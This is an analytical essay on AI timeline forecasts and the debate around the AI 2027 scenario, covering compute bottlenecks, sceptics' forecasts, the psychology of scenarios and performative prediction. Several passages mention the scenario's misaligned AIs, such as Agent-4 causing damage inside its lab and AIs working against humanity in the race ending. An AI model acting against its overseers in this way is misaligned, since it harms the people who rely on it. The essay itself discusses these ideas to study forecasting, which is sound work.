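Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Much of a ruler's power comes from other people's obedience, which a clever AI would not automatically have. The AIs in *AI 2027* gain that power because officials and executives hand over their decisions, so the scenario is less vulnerable to this objection than stories in which an AI just outthinks everyone.

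### Controlling use instead of slowing development

Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI arise when people use it, so they don't want governments to slow the development of capabilities. They recommend resilience, which means preparing institutions to notice and absorb harms that nobody foresaw. They also want governments to reduce uncertainty about what AI is doing, and to keep people accountable through liability law and the rules that already govern medicine, finance and other fields. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality.

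This argument is weakest for AI that a company uses only inside its own laboratories. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its damage before OpenBrain sells it to anyone, so a rule about hospitals or banks would not cover it. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and that people need not worry so much about the speed of development. They added in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement were achieved. By July 2026, Narayanan thought it achievable in the laboratory. That September, he called a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, a better target for regulation than computing power. He still doesn't expect such a loop to produce sudden superintelligence. But a rule against closing it would restrict how companies develop AI, so his position is now closer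 than the original essay's to that of people who want to slow development.

### More researchers, same chips

Economists have a standard way to express the doubt about whether AI research can speed itself up. They write output as a function of two inputs, here experimental compute (K) and research labour (L), each equal to 1 today:

progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The value of ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1 − ρ), which is high when replacement is easy. Suppose AI multiplies research labour while the stock of chips stays the same. With perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), extra researchers make up fully for missing chips. With complements (ρ = −0.4, an elasticity of about 0.7), they soon have nothing to work with:

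| Research labour | Perfect substitutes | Elasticity of 1 | Complements (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 2.5 times the progress | 2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 10 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 500,000 | 1,000 | 5.6 |

In the last column, progress can never exceed about 5.7 times today's rate, even with infinitely many researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this argument from Epoch AI. Epoch AI had no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it borrowed the figure of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, and noted that this was already low enough for a software-only explosion to die out.

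Estimates from manufacturing may not apply to AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of the formula. In the first, labour replaces compute easily. In the second, which accounts for useful experiments having to grow along with the largest models, labour hardly replaces compute at all. The data are too limited to show which version is right.

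The first row of the table shows why ordinary experience doesn't help much either. With four times the labour, the three columns differ by less than a factor of 1.4, and they diverge widely only at multiples no company has reached. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the first half of 2026, Todd estimated that researchers who were 1.6 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2. He also reported Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double the pace. Both estimates fit the complements column, but if the fourfold gain yields only slightly less than a doubling, it nearly fits the adjacent column too. For the same reason, METR's finding at Anthropic in November 2026 doesn't rule out a later bottleneck, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises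 it as no observed bottlenecks.

There is also good reason to distrust the last row, because an elasticity that holds for small changes may not hold for enormous ones. The same formula can be applied to a small group of researchers in 2012 with two graphics cards, with both inputs equal to 1. If chips and labour are complements, the formula implies that a million times more chips would make the group at most 5.7 times as productive. That looks badly wrong, since those chips would have let them train models that nobody in 2012 could have built.

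People who expect an intelligence explosion add that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so progress on software partly relieves the shortage of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that this feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo, counters that many important advances work only in large models, so researchers can't find them with small experiments, and every improvement in the best models makes the next test larger.

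Even with enough chips, somebody has to divide up the research and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats progress as limited by either research effort or the capacity to coordinate it, whichever is scarcer. Coordination has usually kept up, but the number of researchers has never grown a thousandfold in a year. Anthropic's teams of AI agents are an early attempt to solve this problem, and if AI becomes good at managing AI, coordination may limit progress less than the shortage of chips does.

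Nobody has refuted the bottleneck argument, but it is weak because it doesn't give a date or a size. A ceiling of 5.7 times today's pace would rule out the later chapters of *AI 2027* but still allow more than five years of research at today's pace in a single year. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* finds that the AI Futures Project differs most sharply from Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, over a quantity that nobody can yet measure and that has no historical parallel.

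### Erdil's twenty years

Unlike most sceptics, Erdil (2025) gave dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he put his median for the automation of all remote work at around 2045, about twenty years away, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He reached the median in two ways.

One argument is based on revenue. Erdil estimated that the world pays people about $20 trillion a year for work they could do from home. He took this as the level AI revenue would have to reach, and used the chip maker Nvidia's sales to track progress towards it. If Nvidia kept growing at its past rate, its sales would reach that level in seven or eight years. He thought its growth would slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled only about twice since, after inflation.

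Going from $100 billion, roughly what the world spent on Nvidia's chips in 2024, to $20 trillion takes about 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is under eight years. If the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, the middle path Erdil considered plausible, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the total rises to more than thirty years. The disputed curve in the *AI 2027* supplement bends the other way, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Erdil had better precedents for a slowdown than Lifland and Jurkovic had for an acceleration, but his view was still a judgement about the future.

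His other approach compares chips with brains. He assumed that AI would at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaced. At the end of 2024, Nvidia's data centre chips together had about one two-thousandth of the computing power he attributed to the world's eight billion brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the brains' total in twenty years. This approach resembles Cotra's anchor but applies to running AI instead of training it. It has a similar weakness, because nobody knows how efficiently brains or future AIs turn computation into useful work.

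The early evidence on revenue has gone against Erdil. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Erdil also saw no reason to expect AI revenue per chip to rise dramatically before AI had automated much of the economy. But the price of renting chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months. Growth could still slow before revenue reaches $20 trillion, and part of the jump in revenue growth came from Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. Even so, anyone who adopted the twenty-year estimate because of the revenue trend should have shortened it.

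By November 2026, Erdil had shortened his timeline to 2040. His forecast for rapid software progress changed more. In 2025, he gave about a 10% chance that AI software would, at some point in the next decade, improve ten times faster without much growth in chips. In the later debate, he gave a 10–20% chance of similar runaway progress within three years.

### Abilities that models lack

Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that language models do not learn on the job as people do. He saw no obvious way to add this ability, so he expected AI to disappoint employers for years. A new employee is often not much use in the first month but becomes valuable by learning the company's habits, noticing failures and correcting them. A language model does not retain what it learned in earlier sessions. Users can write longer instructions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each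 pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written notes. He gave even odds that AI could handle a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

AI systems still could not learn on the job in July 2026, when Narayanan described how people sleep on a problem and come back with a better grasp of it. However, this has held AI back much less than the argument implied. The best measured time horizon rose from one hour to about twelve in the year to February 2026, even though the problem remained unsolved. Companies also release new models every few months, so a better-trained model soon replaces one that can't learn on the job. Neither of Patel's dates had arrived by the end of 2026, but by then he expected superintelligence by 2030, two years before his old date for learning on the job.

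Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks from 2023 onwards that language models have a flaw that more training can't fix. They produce text one piece at a time. If each piece has a small chance e of leaving the set of good answers, and there is no way back, the chance that an answer of n pieces stays correct is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces of text is right 37% of the time and an answer of 10,000 pieces almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the premise that a model can't recover from a mistake turned out to be wrong. Models now notice mistakes, run their own code and try again, and a task that takes a person twelve hours involves far more than 10,000 pieces of text. LeCun also said in 2022 that no model trained on text alone would learn that pushing a table moves the object on it. Later models answer such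 questions easily. His broader claim, that AI needs a different design to understand the physical world as animals do, has no deadline, and tests made of software tasks can't settle it. If correct, the claim would matter a great deal for robots but rather little for whether AI can take over AI research.

Gary Marcus, whom the *AI 2027* team asked for comments, said in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". This was wrong as a forecast of what AI would be able to do. He also argued that neural networks would need help from explicit symbols and rules, and in 2025 he said he had been proved right because the best models had begun to write and run ordinary programs. He has a point, but his thesis allows so many kinds of hybrid that it is of little use for predicting when anything will happen.

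Marcus's complaint that the models are unreliable has held up better. Narayanan's group measured about a dozen aspects of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A score of 70% can mean that an agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks, so a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for its staff. It can also mean that the agent fails unpredictably on 30% of its attempts at any task, which makes it almost useless without supervision. Low reliability is consistent with the gap between what models do in tests and what employers let them do. It is less of an obstacle where a program can check each result and discard the failures, as in much of AI research.

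Claims about AI's creativity have become outdated fastest. In his keynote, Narayanan said language models were nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, though he allowed for exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. By the end of the year, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so his claim no longer holds there. It may still hold in sciences where ideas are harder to check. By September he was already setting such limitations aside in his argument about AI research, because AI developers might soon overcome them.

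### Capability dates and economic dates

Erdil forecasts a long gap between the automation of remote work and rapid economic growth. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American economic growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060, at least ten years after the median he gave in 2025 for the automation of remote work.

Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately separate their forecast of AI's effects from the progress of its capabilities. When GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, their essay attracted a surge of interest, which they told their new readers made no sense. They expected slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so the strength or weakness of a new model was not evidence for or against their view. The proofs and time horizons of 2026 therefore don't affect most of their thesis. A large fall in programmer employment or a sudden rise in economic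 growth would count against it. When asked what 2027 would look like, they had said it would be much like 2025, and they give no date for the transformation they expect beyond "decades".

Slow adoption is equally weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because its decisive events happen inside one company while most businesses are still learning to use the previous year's model. Erdil, by contrast, expects AI progress to accelerate greatly only after AI has automated much of the economy, because only a growing economy can supply the chips and data. A government that agreed with him could wait for signs of this automation in employment and electricity use before intervening. If *AI 2027* is right, those figures would still look normal after the chance to intervene had passed.

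## The 2025 debate over whether detailed scenarios inform or mislead

A government that can't wait for employment figures has to act on a forecast instead. *AI 2027* offered one, and for the rest of 2025 people argued about whether it helped. They disagreed partly about probability, and psychologists had been running experiments on how people judge probability since the early 1980s. They also disagreed about how a published forecast affects its readers.

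### What the detail is for

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which raise questions that a general discussion misses, even though nobody expects a war to follow the script. They also say that describing a possibility in full can make it look more or less likely. Yoshua Bengio similarly writes in his endorsement on the scenario's website that nobody can predict the future, but a story like this can help people notice important questions. Kokotajlo applies the argument to policy too, and told Lawfare's podcast that many plans prove unworkable once someone games out how they would be carried out.

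The best evidence for this view came from a critic, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) focused on how the story ends rather than on the fast dates that most other critics had attacked. He objected that the leading AI gains enormous destructive power within a few years while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Medicine makes huge advances in the same story, he argued, so people should also be much better protected against an engineered virus. Because the scenario named a weapon and a year, Buterin could ask what protection would exist by then, which he could not have done if it had claimed only that superintelligence could kill everyone.

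Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, linked to the essay on the forum LessWrong the next day and replied in more than a dozen comments. One answer to Buterin is already in the scenario's race ending, where nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to people, so the most capable systems that could build the defences are working against humanity. The dispute is then about whether weaker but trustworthy AIs would be available in time. That question is much narrower than whether AI is dangerous, and researchers can work on it.

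The claim that detail makes a forecast checkable is only partly right, because *AI 2027*, like Kokotajlo's 2021 story, dates its events without giving their probabilities. A public forecasting series later partly addressed this by splitting the scenario into separate milestones for AI capabilities, the race with China and government oversight, and inviting people to put a probability on each.

The detail can also hide which parts of a scenario have little evidence behind them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their account up to the end of 2026 relies heavily on extending measured trends and is much better grounded than the rest. When the story reaches October 2027, they compare their task to guessing the moves of a far better chess player. They kept the story just as concrete after that because they thought that stopping at an abstract claim would lose much of its value. They note the weaker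 grounding in boxes beside the text, but someone who reads only the story will find its account of 2029 as precise as its account of 2025.

When Sun raised the complaint that *AI 2027* is "just sci-fi", Kokotajlo replied that most fiction is meant to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to predict what would happen. That is a fair description of his aim, but readers are still subject to the well-documented effects of a good story.

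### Ten likely steps

Take an invented scenario with ten steps, each of which has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step is a good bet, but the chance of the whole story is:

0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%

If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%. Each step would need a chance of about 93% for the whole scenario to have even odds. The scenario may still be the most likely one available, because a version in which one particular step fails and the other nine happen has a chance of only 2.7%, a quarter of the original's. A forecaster can therefore choose the most likely scenario and still have about an 89% chance of getting at least one step wrong.

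The result is different if 80% is the chance of each step judged separately, because the steps of a real scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate, which would give each step a 95% chance, and a 25% chance that it is hard, which would give each step a 35% chance. Each step judged separately still has an 80% chance (0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35%), but the chance of all ten is about 45% (0.75 × 0.95¹⁰, plus a negligible amount from the hard case). Critics who multiply separate estimates for the premises of *AI 2027* can therefore make the story look several times less likely than their own beliefs imply.

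People could lose control of AI through many other sequences of events, including ones that end in 2031 instead of 2027 or involve no Chinese theft. Neither 11% nor 45% is therefore the chance of that ending, and the length of the chain does not show that the danger is small.

The more common mistake is to find the story more convincing as it gets longer. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in a paper of 1983. In April 1982 they asked 245 students in British Columbia to estimate the chances of events in the following year. In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half of each group judged an event by itself, and the other half judged the same event together with a possible cause. The second version can't be more probable than the first, because it requires the event and something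 else as well. These are the average estimates (geometric means):

| Who judged | Event in 1983 | By itself | Added cause | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

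The professionals rated the diplomatic crisis more than three times as likely when the scenario also included an invasion. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that describes the experiment, ends with a question about how many details the reader's favourite futurist adds to his predictions.

Another of their experiments suggests why this happens. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. 58% chose the second, which can't be more probable than the first. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the share fell to 29%. The causal link between age and heart attacks accounted for much of the error, and a scenario consists almost entirely of causal links.

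The answers about the Polish invasion may be defensible. People who saw only the diplomatic crisis may not have thought of an invasion, and those who also read about the invasion may have reasonably concluded that a crisis was more likely than they would have guessed. In that case the low estimate was the mistake and the story corrected it, which is what scenario writers hope to do. The experiment can't rule this out, since each person saw only one version. The same defence is weak for the heart attack answers, because those students saw both statements side by side.

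The error also shrinks when people are asked for counts instead of percentages. Asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men over 55 who had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the error, and when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. Scenario writers could easily use this format by stating in how many of 100 futures each main step happens, and in how many they all do.

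Tversky and Kahneman thought a scenario could stimulate the imagination or show that an outcome was feasible, but that using one as the main way to judge probability could be "highly misleading". Astral Codex Ten introduced *AI 2027* in the hope that it would make the team's timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed. Prompting specific disagreement fits what the psychologists recommended, but trying to make a timeline feel plausible is riskier, because a detailed causal story can do that whether or not the timeline is right.

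### Asking experts to imagine more futures

Considering several contrasting scenarios can mislead forecasters too. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes a test by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected experts' political forecasts for almost twenty years. Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, some of these experts first estimated how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. They then considered more specific futures, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, and gave each a probability. These added up to 158% on average.

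A hypothetical example shows how this distorts a forecast. An expert first gives Canada a 10% chance of breaking up and a 90% chance of staying united. She then imagines six ways it could break up and gives each a 10% chance, which raises her total for a break-up to 60%. Her scenarios for a united Canada add up to 98%, so her probabilities total 158%. If she scales them down to total 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 38%, nearly four times her original estimate, though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

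The flexible thinkers Tetlock called "foxes", usually his best forecasters, did worst. Their probabilities added up to 209% on average, and after they scaled them back to 100%, they were no more accurate than the "hedgehogs", who fit everything to one big idea and dismissed the odd possibilities. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most vulnerable.

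The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exercise covered only Canada and the Japanese economy. Canada stayed together, so anything that raised a forecaster's odds of a break-up was bound to hurt their score. In a country that did break up, the same exercise might have improved the experts' scores. But probabilities that total 158% are wrong whatever the outcome, because they should add up to 100%.

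These results count more against sets of scenarios than against *AI 2027*, which tells one main story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with infinite time the team would have portrayed a whole spread of futures. A spread would have made it harder to mistake the story for the only possibility, but readers who judged each future by its vividness could have thought all of them too likely. Training seems to help. In a later forecasting tournament, some participants were taught to develop scenarios and to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. The course took less than an hour a year, and Collins describes it in *Better forecasting* as a rare case where teaching people about their biases improved their decisions.

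Defenders of *AI 2027* usually reply that it only illustrates a forecast, and that the probabilities are in its supplements and footnotes. Kokotajlo said on the podcast that the real future would probably differ in many ways.

This is a good answer to the charge that the authors confused a vivid story with a likely one, but it is less help to readers who never opened the supplements. The columnist Ross Douthat introduced Kokotajlo on his New York Times podcast by saying that, according to the forecast, "some kind of machine god may be with us" by 2027. His introduction kept the word "may" but left out the authors' later median dates. Forecasters who know that people will repeat their story without its footnotes have good reason to put the probability in the title or the first line.

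### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI companies can affect what those companies and governments do. Investors and officials who believe that superintelligence is two years away may hurry to get there first, which could make the forecast come true, or they may agree to slow down, which could make it false.

In 1954, Herbert Simon studied this problem in elections. Some voters who see a poll join the side that is ahead, and others rally to the side that is behind, so publishing the poll changes the result. Simon proved that there is still a figure a pollster could publish that would be correct after voters reacted to it, as long as a tiny change in the published figure never causes a sudden jump in the vote. On a square graph with the published figure along the bottom and the actual result up the side, the reaction is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right.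 That line must meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where the forecast and the result are equal.

The same reasoning applies to AI forecasts. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that SAR will arrive by some date, and that the more alarming the figure, the harder governments try to prevent it:

actual chance = 60% − 0.5 × p

If the forecaster publishes 60%, governments react and the chance of the event falls to 30%, so her forecast is too high. If she publishes 40%, the chance is 40% and she is right. But if she cares most about preventing the event, she should publish 100%, which lowers the chance to 10%. That is 60 percentage points above the accurate forecast, so anyone who thinks the event would be a catastrophe has a strong temptation to exaggerate.

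Suppose publishing a forecast intensifies a race to develop AI, so that the actual chance of the event is 30% + 0.4 × p, where p is the published probability. If a forecaster publishes 50%, the actual chance is also 50%, and she looks perfectly calibrated. But the chance would have been 30% if she had published zero, so her forecast may have made the event much more likely.

Simon's condition can also fail if governments do nothing until a forecast reaches some threshold and then act forcefully. Suppose the chance of the predicted event is 60% when the published figure is under 50%, and 10% when it is 50% or more. No published figure can then be right, because any figure under 50% is too low and any other is too high. Treaties and emergency laws work more like this than like a response that grows gradually with the forecast, so a forecaster may have no correct number to publish.

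Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave the general problem a definition in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A bank that predicts a borrower will default, for instance, may charge more interest and so make default more likely. They measure the error of a predictive model like this:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

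Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for what happens, ℓ for the penalty when the prediction and the outcome differ, and E for the average. D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to the model. In ordinary machine learning, D doesn't depend on θ. A model is "performatively stable" if no other model would do better on the outcomes it has produced, and "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the outcomes it would produce.

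The forecast that scores best can differ from the stable one, as the example of the slowdown shows. The stable forecast is 40%. But if the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if SAR arrives and 0 if it doesn't), the forecaster scores very slightly better with 42.5%. Forecasting 42.5% lowers the actual chance to 38.75%, which is further from 50% and so easier to predict. A scoring rule can therefore reward forecasters for making the world more predictable as well as for understanding it.

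Checking only whether a forecast came true is a poor way to judge it when its authors hope to change events. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that their scenario would not come true, so if the world slowed down, their warning would have succeeded even though their prediction was wrong. A similar dispute followed the year 2000, when few computers failed and people argued for years about whether repairs had prevented the Year 2000 problem or experts had exaggerated it.

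Besides settling in advance what would count as a slowdown, forecasters can separately score the claims that publication could hardly have influenced. The scenario probably had little effect on how quickly chips improved between 2025 and 2026, so its figures for computing power are a fair test of its authors' judgement. Its predictions about the White House stop being a fair test once people there have read it, because it may have influenced what they did.

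### A reader in the White House

JD Vance, the American Vice President, had probably read *AI 2027* by May 2025. In an interview released on 21 May, he told Douthat that he had read a paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, though he hadn't listened to that episode (Douthat, 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). Vance did not name *AI 2027*, but the guest was almost certainly Kokotajlo. Rodriguez and Cox later wrote that millions of people, including Vance, had read the scenario.

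Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

Some critics took this answer as proof that *AI 2027* had backfired by fueling the race it described. The authors could deny that they were recommending anything, but readers treated the story as advice to beat China. Politicians who must choose between racing and pausing while a rival is two months behind will always choose to race, these critics argued.

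Others replied that American officials had been talking about competition with China for more than a decade, so a story published in April 2025 could hardly have given Vance the idea. They were struck that a vice president was publicly discussing loss of control of AI, and that he had not rejected a pause but had raised the sensible question of whether China would stop too.

The second reading is more convincing about where the race came from, since a congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AI five months before the scenario appeared. But the critics have a point about what readers remember. In *AI 2027*, China asks for a treaty and the Americans turn it down, whereas Vance worried that America would stop and China would carry on. If he read the whole story, the part most favourable to a pause had little effect on his answer. A single remark is weak evidence, and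 it doesn't show what he would have said without reading the scenario. Still, it suggests that a story can reach a very senior reader without conveying its authors' argument.

### Do near dates persuade people?

People who write about short timelines often assume that a near date makes readers take AI more seriously. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 by randomly assigning 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted AI would be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, and each was given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group read no date. Everyone then answered questions about when jobs would disappear, how much this worried them and what the government should do.

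UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that predictions with earlier dates generally did not worry people more than those with later dates, nor did they raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When the three groups given dated predictions were combined, reading a prediction increased concern about unemployment but did not change people's policy preferences.

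Surprisingly, only the 2060 date significantly raised people's worry about losing jobs. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) tentatively suggests that 2060 may have seemed more credible. A clear effect for 2060 and an unclear one for 2026 don't prove that the two dates had different effects, but the explanation fits the results of a Swedish survey of 1,026 people. *When Will AI Transform Society* (2025) found that only 28.4% of them expected AGI at all, and that people tended to place it more than twenty years away. People with such views may feel they can ignore a forecast that AGI is two years away.

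The closest test of a story, rather than a date in a short text, comes from Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*. Each of the 111 AI researchers and engineers surveyed read one of four texts, assigned at random: a near-future scenario from Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, or a news article that didn't mention AGI. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with at the start.

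Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the scenario did no better than the news article. Russell's excerpt got the best reception. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another that the author had naively extended a graph. Only 87 people, about 22 for each text, reached the questions after the reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

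Newcomers may be easier to persuade than experts. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence about the public. If the pattern is real, though, scenarios most influence the readers least able to tell which details matter.

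Stories can also make a risk feel closer even when its expected date stays the same. In two experiments on satellites and science funding, *The As-If Machine* (2026) compared a standard text by experts with an AI tool that helped people imagine how a policy would affect their own lives. The tool increased the sense of closeness by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations more than the experts' text did, and by 0.80 and 0.90 more than writing about an unrelated topic. The AI mostly supplied the structure and physical detail, while the participants supplied the emotions and the first-person view.

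*AI 2027* has plenty of physical detail but is almost entirely about executives, spies and heads of government. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action partly because readers find nothing in them to connect to themselves, and partly because people are reluctant to think about death and have a poor feel for exponential growth. In an experiment with more than 10,000 people, described in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, vivid stories of catastrophe raised concern about future disasters, but people remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

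Detail can also make a scenario less credible. One participant in *The As-If Machine* objected that a 14-month wait for medical care was unrealistic, "especially in life or death situations like cancer". Others accepted the wait but did not accept that cuts to science had caused it. A reader who believes, rightly or not, that one number is wrong may stop trusting the rest of the story.

A date in the title is the detail most open to being proved wrong. The worry is that if 2027 passes without the predicted events, the public will remember a false alarm and ignore the next warning, which may be correct. None of these experiments tested this, because they all measured reactions to dates or dangers that still lay ahead. But it is possible to calculate how much a missed date should reduce trust. Suppose a reader thinks the worried forecasters and the sceptics are equally likely to understand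 AI better. The worried forecasters had given superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the sceptics 2%, which means they had given 80% and 98% to its not arriving. If it doesn't arrive, the reader's confidence in the worried forecasters should fall from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98), or about 45%.

If the forecasters had said 90%, the same quiet year should lower her confidence to about 9%. Readers who remember only the title of *AI 2027* are likely to judge it as if the forecasters had said 90%.

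## December 2025 to October 2026: revised forecasts and scored predictions

Nobody on the *AI 2027* team had given superintelligence anything like a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. On 31 December 2025, the team replaced the calculation behind the scenario with a new model that forecast the automation of coding several years later than before. It then moved the date earlier in April 2026 and again in August. By then, many forecasts made in 2025 had reached their deadlines, and several people checked how they had turned out.

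### The AI Futures Model

*AI 2027* came with one forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder and another for the takeoff after it. The AI Futures Project combined them in a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. AI first takes over coding, which ends with the Automated Coder (AC). It then catches up with the best human researchers in research taste. After that, automated researchers improve AI until it reaches superintelligence. The same loop runs throughout:

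1. Effective compute determines how capable the AIs are.
2. More capable AIs do a larger share of the coding and choose better experiments.
3. Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from them.
4. The lessons improve the algorithms, which raises effective compute.

The simulation also needs an estimate of the effective compute an AC requires. The first version based this on METR's time horizons. Each forecaster chose the horizon an AC would need, and the model calculated the effective compute needed to reach it. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was a horizon of three years of work at 80% reliability.

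The new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it includes a smaller speedup from AI before that point. In the old model, algorithms were improving 5.5 or 8.5 times as fast by the time the superhuman coder arrived. In the new one, a shortage of chips for experiments limits the gains from faster coding.

This makes a big difference to the date. Suppose that automating coding takes six more years of progress at today's pace, and that help from AI raises the pace by a fixed percentage with each month of progress. Those six years of progress would take three years if the pace reaches five times today's by the end, but almost five if it reaches only one and a half times today's.

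METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and offers an alternative with eight. Its main objection is to the parameter behind the superexponential curve, which titotal had criticized in the old model. Changing that parameter could move the forecast date for the AC from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Model's extra detail allowed forecasters to examine what happens after coding is automated, which the old trend line couldn't show, but it didn't make the date more certain.

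### Later, then earlier

Newspapers treated the new model as a retreat. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Several newspapers compared an old mode with a new median, and they attributed to Kokotajlo a date that came from Lifland's inputs, which the model's website showed by default. In its January clarification, the AI Futures Project said it had changed the default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

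The clarification also listed the two men's AGI medians over the years. The "delay" looks small compared with the earlier changes. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Lifland had forgotten why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thought it was partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. That is a reason not to treat forecasts by people who work together as independent.

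These are the team's median dates for the AC since then:

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

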